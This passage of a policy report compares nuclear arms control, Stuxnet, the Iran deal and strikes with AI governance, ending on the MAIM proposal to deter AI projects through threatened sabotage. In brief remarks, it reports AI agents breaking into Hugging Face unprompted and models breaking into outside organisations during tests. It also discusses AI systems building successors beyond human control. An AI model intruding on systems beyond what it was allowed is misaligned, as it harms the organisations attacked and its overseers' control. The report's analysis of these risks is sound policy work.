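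For AI, the easy end of the scale includes test methods, warnings about failures and general advice on guarding model weights. Chinese developers can read OpenAI's public report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, for example, as easily as American ones can. At the hard end, engineers would help a rival build monitoring into the system that trains and runs its models. They would have to know how that system worked, and might learn methods that the rival regards as its main advantage. Ding applies his argument to proposals for "permissive action links for AI", which would need this closer cooperation if they had to fit inside each developer's systems.

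Some safety methods also make AI more powerful. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful to an army. Advice on protecting a model's weights would keep them from criminals, but also make them harder to reach for spies from the country giving it. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon seems safer, though a detailed test could reveal what the tester knows about such weapons.

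Paying for verification equipment would avoid some of these problems, because the equipment need not improve anyone's models. Who made the equipment would matter more than the money. China would suspect that an American monitoring device was being used to spy, and the United States would suspect that a Chinese one was designed to hide violations. The two governments could pay for a joint design, let each side's engineers take apart randomly chosen units, and install the rest. This arrangement would be closer to the joint nuclear test measurements of 1988 than to Nunn-Lugar aid.

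The main difference from the 1990s is what the recipient wants. Russia was poor and needed help to guard or destroy weapons that were mostly surplus. The leading AI developers in the United States and China are rich and racing to build the systems a rival would want them to limit, so an offer to pay for security would not slow them down. Even Russia lost interest in American help once it could pay for the work.

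Nunn-Lugar may be a better guide to the AI dangers that arise when a developer or country is weak. A developer that ran out of money could leave behind dangerous model weights, unpaid security staff and researchers looking for work. A government could buy the weights, as the United States bought Kazakhstan's uranium, but it would have to be sure that nobody had kept a copy. Countries that host large data centres but have little security expertise might also welcome equipment and training.

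### Pauses and matching pledges by AI companies in 2026

Rich competitors can still copy each other's restraint, as Bush and Gorbachev did. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". It called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the speed of progress, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for others. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed and pledged to match that commitment.

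Like the cuts of 1991, the pledge to embed evaluators was a voluntary first step that a rival quickly promised to copy, without a treaty or a vote. In 1991 the two presidents promised to remove weapons but gave each other no way to check. The two AI companies offered a way to check, but their pledge did not limit what they could build, so embedded evaluators are closer to a confidence-building measure than to arms control. They could make a later limit easier to agree, because people who could verify it would already be in place. How much they can verify depends on what they are allowed to see and publish, and on whether the company can send them away. Because the pledge came from two American companies, it gives China no commitment from the US government and puts no evaluators in Chinese laboratories.

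The companies' pauses that summer restricted their work, at least for a time. OpenAI announced in August, after the Hugging Face attack, that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, said on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in its additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

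Each company was reacting mainly to failures in its own systems, and neither made its pause depend on what a rival did. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together, although his own company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns. A company that pauses alone loses time to its competitors. Bush faced much less of that pressure in 1991, because his rival was collapsing and his generals could spare the weapons he was giving up. Anthropic had responded to the pressure in February 2026, when it dropped a promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the new policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

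## Stuxnet: sabotage of Iran's centrifuges by software

Stuxnet was software that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme while the plant's operators saw normal readings on their screens. The United States and Israel reportedly used it in secret, whereas Nunn-Lugar needed the consent of the governments that held the weapons. Security researchers found and named Stuxnet in 2010. It is the first publicly known case of computer code destroying industrial equipment.

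### The plant at Natanz

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities, including a large enrichment plant near Natanz. IAEA inspectors arrived in February 2003 and found the programme much further along than they had expected. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment in November 2004 while it negotiated with European governments, but the talks stalled and Iran ended the suspension in August 2005.

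The plant's two underground halls had room for about 50,000 centrifuges. Iran began filling them with the IR-1, a Pakistani design whose thin aluminium rotor breaks easily if it vibrates. Engineers connected the machines in chains of 164, called cascades, and 18 cascades made up a module.

Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent of the IR-1 centrifuges could fail in a normal year, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Iran had therefore designed the plant so that crews could replace broken machines quickly.

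### The reported operation

Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted responsibility for Stuxnet, as the Slovenian news site Siol.net notes in *Tajno orožje za napad na Iran, o katerem niso smeli govoriti* (2026). Most of what the public knows comes from the journalists David Sanger and Kim Zetter and from researchers who analyzed its code.

*The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) summarises the journalists' account. Israel was pressing to bomb Natanz. President George W. Bush did not want to back an attack so soon after invading Iraq, but feared that diplomacy alone would give Iran time to expand. He asked for a third option, and military planners suggested sabotage by software. The operation became known as Olympic Games.

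Preparations had begun by November 2005, according to *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, a May 2026 article in Zetter's newsletter Zero Day. The developers tested the software in the United States early in 2006, and Bush approved the operation after seeing the results. Because the control computers at Natanz were not connected to the internet, someone had to carry the software in. A Dutch mole reportedly did so in the autumn of 2007.

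The software disrupted the centrifuges intermittently. A version active by late 2007 interfered with valves in some of the cascades, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). A later version changed the rotors' speed, which could make them vibrate until they broke. Meanwhile, the control room displayed earlier readings from normal operation. According to Sanger, managers blamed human error.

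To stay hidden, the attackers had to limit the damage they did, because a sudden collapse of the whole plant would have made engineers suspicious. The German security specialist Ralph Langner, whose analysis readers debated at Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), estimated that hiding the attack accounted for more than half of the development cost.

### Discovery in 2010

Stuxnet went undetected for about three years. Sergey Ulasen, a Belarusian security expert, identified it in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside Natanz and made some of them crash.

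Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it infected. From these records, the American security firm Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran, which the attackers had targeted in three waves over ten months, according to *Symantec Report Says That Stuxnet Malware Aimed At Five Iranian Facilities* (2011). Gupta writes in *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters* that these were companies that supplied Natanz and whose staff often visited it.

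Langner and Symantec also found that the destructive part of Stuxnet would run only on a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. Albright and colleagues then matched details in the code to what they knew about the IR-1 centrifuge. In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, said that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

### What the inspectors counted

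IAEA inspectors visited Natanz regularly throughout the operation and published counts every three months. The worst trouble was in the second module, for which Albright and colleagues compiled these figures:

| Date | Cascades enriching uranium | Cascades under vacuum but without uranium | Cascades out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
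| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The 11 cascades out of use in January held 1,804 centrifuges, but Iran may have disconnected some that still worked. Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak in November 2009. At the normal failure rate of 10 percent a year, a plant of that size would lose about 220 centrifuges in three months, so 1,000 is more than four times the usual loss.

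Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during those three months and then held steady, probably because the cascades that dropped out had been spinning empty. The table shows six cascades enriching uranium in both November and January. Iran therefore lost mainly capacity that it was not yet using. Even so, output was well below what the machines should have achieved, and during 2010 the plant used more uranium gas for each kilogram it produced.

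The loss from Stuxnet is barely visible over a longer period. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to an article by the Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes military intervention.

### The dispute over delay

Early reports described Stuxnet as a major setback for Iran's nuclear program. World Politics Review's *Stuxnet and Cyberpower in War* repeated The New York Times' January 2011 account that it had caused a significant delay. Sanger later reported that the Obama administration had internally estimated the delay at eighteen months to two years.

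Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued from the IAEA's figures that the 2009 attack was neither very effective nor well timed. She accepted that the programme might have grown faster without it, but said "it is evident that there was no setback during that period", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*. She thought Iran might even have gained, because it became more careful about protecting its plants while other governments believed they had more time than they did. A few months' delay could have been very valuable if Iran had been rushing to make weapons-grade uranium, but Iran was not doing so in 2009.

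Albright and colleagues took a middle position in a February 2011 update. Iran Times quotes their conclusion that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. They also thought Iran might be running short of materials for more IR-1 centrifuges, in which case each broken machine reduced the number Iran could ever install.

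The counts give a rough estimate of the direct loss. Between the end of January and late May 2010, Iran reduced the number of cascades out of use from 11 to five, or about one every 19 days. At that pace, it could have restored all 11 in just under seven months, although progress had stopped by August. A delay of a year or more would have to include time spent looking for the cause, or expansion that Iran postponed because it no longer trusted its equipment.

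Such additions are guesses, because nobody can observe how fast Iran would have expanded without the sabotage. The machines might have broken anyway. Albright and colleagues considered a bad batch of parts as a possible cause, though they found it odd that such a batch would have run for so long before failing. The counts also miss any centrifuge that broke and was replaced between two of them. Early 2009 is an imperfect baseline too, since the first version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007 and may already have been slowing the plant.

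The dispute is harder to settle because the two sides disagree about the goal. Barzashka measures Iran's growing ability to make bomb material, while officials who credit Stuxnet with a long delay compare the programme with how large it might have become without the attack, so each can be right by their own measure.

### A second sabotage program

Research published in 2026 makes it even harder to isolate Stuxnet's effect. In April the security company SentinelOne described Fast16, a program dating from 2005. Symantec's analysts reported in May that it had interfered with computer simulations of the explosions used to set off a nuclear bomb. Fast16 made promising bomb designs look like failures so that engineers would waste time fixing them, whereas Stuxnet hid real failures at the plant.

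The first reports said that Fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet. Zero Day corrects this by noting that work on Stuxnet was also under way in 2005, and it presents the two as parts of one campaign. Albright told Zetter that the timing and the focus on uranium pointed to Iran, though he could not rule out North Korea or Syria.

It is less certain that anyone used Fast16, and Siol.net says there is no proof. Zetter thinks its mention in a leaked US National Security Agency tool suggests that someone did. Symantec's analysts also noticed that its developers had added support for different versions of the simulation software out of order, as if to match what their victims had installed. But if Fast16 did make a team spend months revising a sound design, IAEA inspectors would have had nothing to count.

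The political scientist Jon Lindsay now sees Stuxnet as part of about two decades of secret campaigns, according to the Hertie School, a Berlin university where he was due to speak. Albright and colleagues mention another operation, in which a foreign intelligence service reportedly tampered with electrical equipment that Iran had bought from Turkey. Sanctions and export controls were also slowing the programme.

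### What the attackers had to know

Iran had never told the IAEA exactly which control equipment Natanz used, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm in 2010 that it matched the equipment the code targeted. If it did, the attackers had information about the plant that the IAEA lacked. They also needed a place to test the software and a person who could get it into the plant.

Software sabotage of this kind therefore works best against a site that the attacker has already found and can study for years. Natanz had been public knowledge since 2002. Stuxnet would have been useless against an undiscovered plant, and a government that fears sabotage has a reason to build in secret.

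A state that fears sabotage has a reason to tell inspectors less. The IAEA's reports showed everyone, including the attackers, how many of Iran's centrifuges were running and how many were not. Governments asked to declare their AI data centres would worry about giving saboteurs similar information.

### Consequences outside Natanz

Albright and colleagues explain that Stuxnet had to spread through many other computers to reach the isolated control system. It infected more than 60,000. Over a third of them, or nearly half by some counts, were outside Iran, in countries that included the United States and Germany. Most of the infected computers suffered little harm because the destructive part of the code did not run on them. But their owners had to remove Stuxnet, and anyone could study the code. Albright and colleagues worried that a hostile state might adapt it to attack American power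 grids.

The attackers benefited from staying silent, because Iran could play down the damage and no government had to defend the operation in public or retaliate. But their silence also meant that the case set no public rule about which targets are acceptable or how a victim may respond. By contrast, each captain knew the rules of the 1972 naval agreement. The lack of a public rule matters for MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction), a proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, because a threat can only deter a government that understands it.

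Some writers say that Stuxnet pushed Iran to build up its own cyber forces. Aanonsen traces this claim through the literature, which often cites a 2012 attack in which software erased data and disabled about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. American officials blamed Iran for the attack. The timing fits this claim, but Iran's government had another motive, since it had faced large protests organised partly online in 2009. An article in War on the Rocks advises scepticism towards confident claims that such operations do or do not cause a backlash. Stuxnet probably sped up a programme that Iran would have wanted anyway.

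### Is attack easier than defence?

In 2013 Lindsay disputed the view of many officials that Stuxnet proved software gives attackers, even weak ones, the advantage. He argued that the operation was so complicated that it favoured strong states over weaker ones, and that its difficulty showed defence was more feasible than people assumed. He added that such attacks are most attractive while deterrence is working, because states that fear open war look for ways to hurt each other without starting one. The same fear limits how much damage they dare to do.

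Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, objects to treating the question as one about technology in general. Her measure compares two quantities for a particular attacker and defender:

- the value of the attack to the attacker, minus its cost
- the value of the defence to the defender, minus its cost

Both costs depend heavily on how well each organisation manages its people and systems. Slayton also argues that attackers lose much of their advantage when they try to break machinery instead of stealing data, because they must understand the machinery as well as the computers. In a policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, she concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than the defenders and achieved relatively little.

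The value of the attack is the least certain part of any such calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operation cost $300 million and destroyed machines worth only $30 million. If it also reduced the chance of a $10 billion war by five percentage points, that reduction was worth another $500 million to the attackers, more than the operation cost. Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, and nobody can say how much of that was due to Stuxnet. In a review of Slayton for ISSF, an online forum on security studies, Brandon Valeriano suggested that scholars should pay more attention to this payoff than to the costs.

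Another political scientist, Lennart Maschmeyer, argues that improving the speed, intensity or control of these operations usually weakens the other two. Stuxnet fits this well. It took years to prepare and did its damage gradually, and its makers still lost control of where it spread. Jason Healey replies that such operations look weak partly because states have not yet tried to cause the worst effects they could, and that the effects of repeated attacks may add up.

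AI may change the cost of such operations. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI makes cyber operations more efficient but not more effective. That may be too cautious about ordinary networks, given that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone telling them to. SentinelOne's researchers also needed AI to understand Fast16 after years of failed attempts. But cheaper code would have cut only part of the cost of Olympic Games. The attackers would still have needed to know what was inside Natanz, test their software on similar machines and make the damage look accidental.

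### Natanz and an AI data centre

Natanz was vulnerable partly because its centrifuges were all alike, so a method that broke one IR-1 could break thousands. A large AI data centre has the same weakness, with tens of thousands of identical chips running the same software.

The chips are much less fragile, however. They have no moving parts, and they slow down or switch off when they get too hot. Faults are common but usually easy to recover from. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so after a failure they normally lose only the work since the last copy. Such frequent faults could hide sabotage, as the IR-1's poor reliability did, but each fault would do less lasting harm.

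Iran had very few enrichment sites, and it could not quickly move a centrifuge cascade to another country. The largest AI data centres are also few and easy to find, so a rival could study them for years. But a developer can rent chips elsewhere and continue from a saved copy of the weights, if someone has enough spare capacity. Sabotage would do the most damage during the largest training runs, because only a few sites can handle them.

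Iran's crews could swap a broken centrifuge quickly, but sanctions limited the supply of parts for new ones. A rich American company that lost AI chips might wait months for more, though it could pay for priority or rent chips. A Chinese company under American export controls would be closer to Iran's position.

An AI company would also have advantages that Iran lacked in 2007. Engineers then had little reason to think that a computer might be showing them false information, but today they know about Stuxnet. The larger companies also employ skilled security staff. But a data centre that serves customers is connected to the internet, and suppliers and contractors enter and leave it, much as they did at Natanz.

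Fast16 may be a closer precedent for AI than Stuxnet, because it corrupted results and left the machines intact. SentinelOne's researchers, quoted in Paganini's *Fast16*, call the malware a "harbinger" of sabotage against very expensive computing work of national importance. If similar sabotage made a new AI model perform badly, its developer might blame its own methods for months, just as a bomb designer might have blamed his calculations. The developer could protect itself by repeating part of the work on separate equipment, since Fast16 relied on infecting every computer on the network so that all gave the same wrong answer.

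## The 2015 Iran agreement and the airstrikes that followed its collapse

Iran's enrichment programme grew despite sabotage. By early 2015 Iran had installed 18,458 IR-1 centrifuges, about 10,180 of them running, and 1,008 of a faster model, the IR-2m, according to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015). On 14 July that year Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Under the agreement, Iran would limit the programme in return for relief from sanctions.

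### What Iran accepted

The text published by the UN Security Council (2016) sets these main limits:

| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent uranium-235 | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium gas at that level, or the equivalent | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 IR-1s, all at Natanz | 10 years |
| Fordow, a second plant built inside a mountain | No enrichment and no nuclear material | 15 years |
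| Extracting plutonium from used fuel | None | 15 years |
| Access to Natanz | Daily if inspectors ask | 15 years |
| Centrifuge rotor tubes | Continuous monitoring | 20 years |
| Uranium ore concentrate | Continuous monitoring | 25 years |

Iran also agreed to rebuild an unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would make less plutonium, and to apply the Additional Protocol. Instruments in the pipes at Natanz would measure the enrichment level continuously, and electronic seals would report any tampering. The longest monitoring periods covered uranium ore and centrifuge rotors because a secret enrichment plant would have needed a hidden supply of both.

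The IAEA could request access to an undeclared site if it suspected hidden nuclear work there and Iran's explanation did not satisfy it. The IAEA and Iran then had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the agreement's eight parties had seven days to decide, by five votes if necessary, what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to comply. The United States and its European partners held five of the eight seats, so Iran, Russia and China could not block a visit.

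Opponents complained that the full 24 days gave Iran time to clean up. That was probably true of a room used for computer work or tests with ordinary explosives. Uranium particles are much harder to remove, and particle sampling had exposed North Korea's false declaration in 1992.

### How the limits lengthened breakout time

Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, though building the bomb would take longer. American negotiators had instructions to extend breakout time from weeks to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

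Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). If W is the work still needed for a bomb, N the number of centrifuges and s the work each does in a year, the breakout time in years is

T = W / (N × s)

In *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written for the Washington Institute shortly before the agreement, former IAEA safeguards head Olli Heinonen estimated how quickly Iran could enrich enough uranium for one bomb. Starting from natural uranium, this takes about 5,000 separative work units (SWU). An IR-1 centrifuge does up to 1 SWU a year, so 9,000 of them would need just under seven months. Iran could cut that to three months by starting with its several tonnes of uranium at 3.5 percent, because much of the enrichment work was already done. If it also ran all 18,000 of its IR-1s, it would need only four to six weeks.

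The 5,060 machines allowed under the agreement would have needed 5,000/5,060 of a year, or almost exactly 12 months. The permitted stock of 300 kilograms of the gas contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of a bomb's worth, and judging by Heinonen's figures it would have shortened the time by only about a month. But many IR-1s did only 0.75 SWU a year, and at that rate the machines would have needed nearly 16 months instead of 12.

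The centrifuges in storage made the one-year breakout estimate less certain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *The Nuclear Deal in Charts, Assuming a Revived Nuclear Deal* explains that American officials assumed Iran would not reinstall its IR-2ms during a breakout. At Heinonen's figure of 5 SWU a year per machine, 1,000 IR-2ms would have doubled Iran's enrichment capacity and cut the breakout time to about six months, plus installation time.

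Other governments would also have lost part of the year before they knew anything was wrong. Heinonen thought inspectors would notice an open breakout within about two weeks. If Iran tried to conceal it, laboratory tests and repeat samples could take three months, leaving nine months to respond. He considered a secret plant the hardest case, because inspectors would first have to find it.

### Compliance, withdrawal and 60 percent

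Before sanctions relief began on 16 January 2016, the IAEA certified that Iran had disposed of 98 percent of its enriched uranium, removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and stopped enriching at Fordow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Over the next two years, the agency regularly reported that Iran was within the limits on uranium and centrifuges. Twice in 2016, Iran's stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, slightly exceeded the agreed 130 tonnes.

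President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. He objected that the main limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Iran kept to the limits for about another year while European governments tried, without much success, to protect its trade. From mid-2019 Iran broke the limits one by one. Albright and Burkhard (2020) calculated in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* that Iran's breakout time had fallen to about 3.8 months by late February 2020.

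Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. In February it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of the workshops that made centrifuge parts. In April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 percent. Talks on reviving the agreement stalled the following year.

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the start. Heinonen told The Jerusalem Post (*Ex-IAEA official to 'Post': Iran cutting nuclear breakout time by two months*) that reaching 20 percent takes about 85 percent of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium. By the standard formula, going from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 60 separative work units for one bomb, if Iran could leave plenty of uranium-235 in the waste. A single cascade of 164 IR-2m centrifuges could do that in about a month. A country with a large stock at 60 percent therefore no longer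 needs a plant the size of Natanz to make weapons-grade uranium.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that nobody from the agency has ever seen the plant or confirmed exactly where it is.

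The United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, along with the unfinished reactor near Arak.

Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, which leaked within days, found that they had set it back only a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security found severe damage at all three sites but cautioned that Iran might still have some of its sensitive capabilities. These estimates rest largely on satellite images and secret intelligence, because inspectors have not been inside the bombed plants.

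The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and Iran's foreign minister signed a plan in Cairo to resume inspections. That same month, the UN sanctions that had been lifted under the 2015 agreement came back into force. Iran cancelled the Cairo plan on 20 November, the day the agency's Board passed another resolution demanding information about Iran's uranium.

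### The missing uranium and the war of 2026

When the bombing began, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent. That contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports the same number from experts. Iran had kept some of the uranium in tunnels at Isfahan. In February 2026 the IAEA reported that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at a tunnel entrance. The images could not show whether the vehicles were moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

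American and Iranian officials held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a war whose heaviest fighting lasted until April. In March, satellite images showed damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr power station. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in June and September but to no other declared site.

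The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any action by the Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Later that month, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept inspections as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

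On 13 November the IAEA reported that it still could not locate the 440.9 kilograms, or another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium, and could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of it. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) notes that inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025. The United States was by then offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the offer might tempt inspectors to spy for Washington.

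In December 2025, Iran also began building a large site inside a mountain at Behjatabad, between Isfahan and Natanz, according to Gulf News' *Iran’s mysterious underground complex* (2026). The site's purpose is unknown, and no published evidence connects it to the missing uranium.

### Did the agreement work, or only postpone the problem?

Supporters of the agreement can argue that the strikes were an attempt to solve a problem that the US withdrawal had created. Iran gave up nearly all its enriched uranium while the agreement was in force. It began enriching to 60 percent, and produced the uranium that inspectors now can't find, only after the United States left in 2018.

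Critics answer that the limits would have ended anyway, with the limit on centrifuge numbers ending in early 2026 and the limits on enrichment and stock in early 2031. By then Iran could have had much better centrifuges. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* treats a breakout time of about four weeks as equivalent to being able to build a bomb. Producing 5,000 SWU in four weeks would take 5,060 centrifuges, each about 13 times as productive as the IR-1, and Heinonen expected new models to be ten to twenty times as productive. Even after the tenth year, the agreement would have let Iran make only 200 a year of each of two advanced types, so it could not have installed that many quickly, but its breakout time would still have shrunk while it complied.

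The critics also doubt that Iran was ever honest. The IAEA has been asking since 2019 about uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared, and Iran has not explained them satisfactorily. Most of the suspected activity dates from before 2004, so it is better evidence of what Iran's leaders once wanted than of cheating on the 2015 agreement.

The record supports the agreement's defenders on the years it lasted. The agreement removed more enriched uranium than the strikes are known to have destroyed, and inspectors could confirm the result. The record can't show what Iran would have done in 2031, though monitoring of centrifuge rotors and uranium ore would have continued for years after that.

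The airstrikes have also achieved something. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair the bombed facilities, and nobody has shown that it has built a weapon. Supporters of the strikes can also point out that by 2025 there was no agreement left to keep and talks on a new one had stalled. But the bombing did not require Iran to account for its uranium, and it gave Iran a reason and an excuse to keep inspectors away.

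### Israel's raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq, before it began operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Saddam Hussein responded by putting far more people and money into secret uranium enrichment. By an often-quoted estimate, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied the Iraqi side, argues that the effort had lacked direction before the raid and that the attack gave it firm political backing.

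Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq lost its route to plutonium and still had no bomb when it went to war with the United States in 1991. Both sides may be right, since the attack could have delayed Iraq's weapons program and also made Iraq more determined to build a bomb. Iraq's enrichment work was harder for other countries to find than the French-built reactor, and inspectors uncovered most of it only after Iraq lost the war.

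Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor is an imperfect guide to Iran. The reactor had not yet made any plutonium, whereas Iran in 2025 already had uranium enriched close to weapons grade and two decades of experience with centrifuges. A secret Iranian programme would start much further ahead than Iraq's did.

### What would an attack on a data centre leave behind?

A data centre is in some ways a better target than buried uranium. Uranium can sit in a sealed container in a tunnel for decades without electricity. A large AI data centre needs a large, constant supply of power and cooling, which is hard to put underground or hide from satellites. An attacker could also see fairly soon whether the owner was rebuilding it.

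An attack that destroyed the building might not destroy the model weights, because the developer could have kept a copy elsewhere. Inspectors in Iran know how many kilograms of uranium they are looking for, but nobody can know how many copies of a file exist. However, weights need chips to run and lose much of their value as better models appear, while Iran's uranium will be as useful in 2050 as it is now.

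The effect of bombing a data centre would therefore depend heavily on timing. Bombing it before a training run finished would resemble the attack on Osirak, since it could stop the dangerous model from being made, at least until the developer resumed from a saved copy on other chips. Bombing it afterwards would be closer to the strikes on Iran. The owner could run fewer copies of the model, but the attacker would still have to worry that the weights had survived.

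The attacker would also lose information. The United States and China have no inspectors in each other's data centres, so neither would now lose anything like the IAEA's near-daily visits in Iran. But each learns about the other's AI from published research, using the other's models, and companies that do business in both countries. An attack would probably end most of that. The surviving engineers could move to smaller, hidden sites, where training would be slower but the attacker would know much less about it. If the two governments had agreed to inspections by then, a strike would end those too, and the country that was hit might treat every later request for access as a search for targets.

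## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project: the MAIM proposal

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would be ready to attack each other's AI projects, for much the same reason that Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants three months later. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage the AI projects of any rival that tries to use them to dominate the world.

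### The argument

Hendrycks and colleagues begin by claiming that sole control of superintelligence would let one state dominate the others. That state could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. They think the most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help and build better successors, which then speed up the research further. The state might also lose control of the result, so even its allies would have reason to fear the project.

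The argument continues that rivals would see this coming, because intelligence agencies already watch foreign AI developers and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Rivals could also stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025), a reply to critics, points out that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Most developers also have weak security, and a powerful state could cut off a rival's chip supply for months or years. A government that expected its project to be sabotaged before completion would have little reason to start it.

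### What is already true and what governments would have to build

MAIM is partly a description of the present. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that governments already have the motive and the means to sabotage each other's AI projects, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to agree on a ladder of responses that starts with covert interference and rises through open cyberattacks to physical strikes. It also advises them to develop inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone. States would build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and would avoid fortifying them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 rested on similar reasoning, since each superpower agreed to stay open to attack.

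Wildeford and Delaney complain in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that the original proposal blurs description and advice. The advice could be bad even if the description is right. If sabotage is likely anyway, a government might do better to protect its data centres than to leave them exposed.

### Prevention in place of retaliation

MAIM's name is modeled on mutual assured destruction (MAD), though it works differently from MAD, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker.

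| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival finishes |
| What the responding state must know | Who attacked | How close the rival's project is to the red line |
| What deterrence depends on | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that stay vulnerable |

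In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that nuclear peace came from each side's confidence that it could retaliate, so neither had to strike first. MAIM instead makes each side's safety depend on attacking in time.

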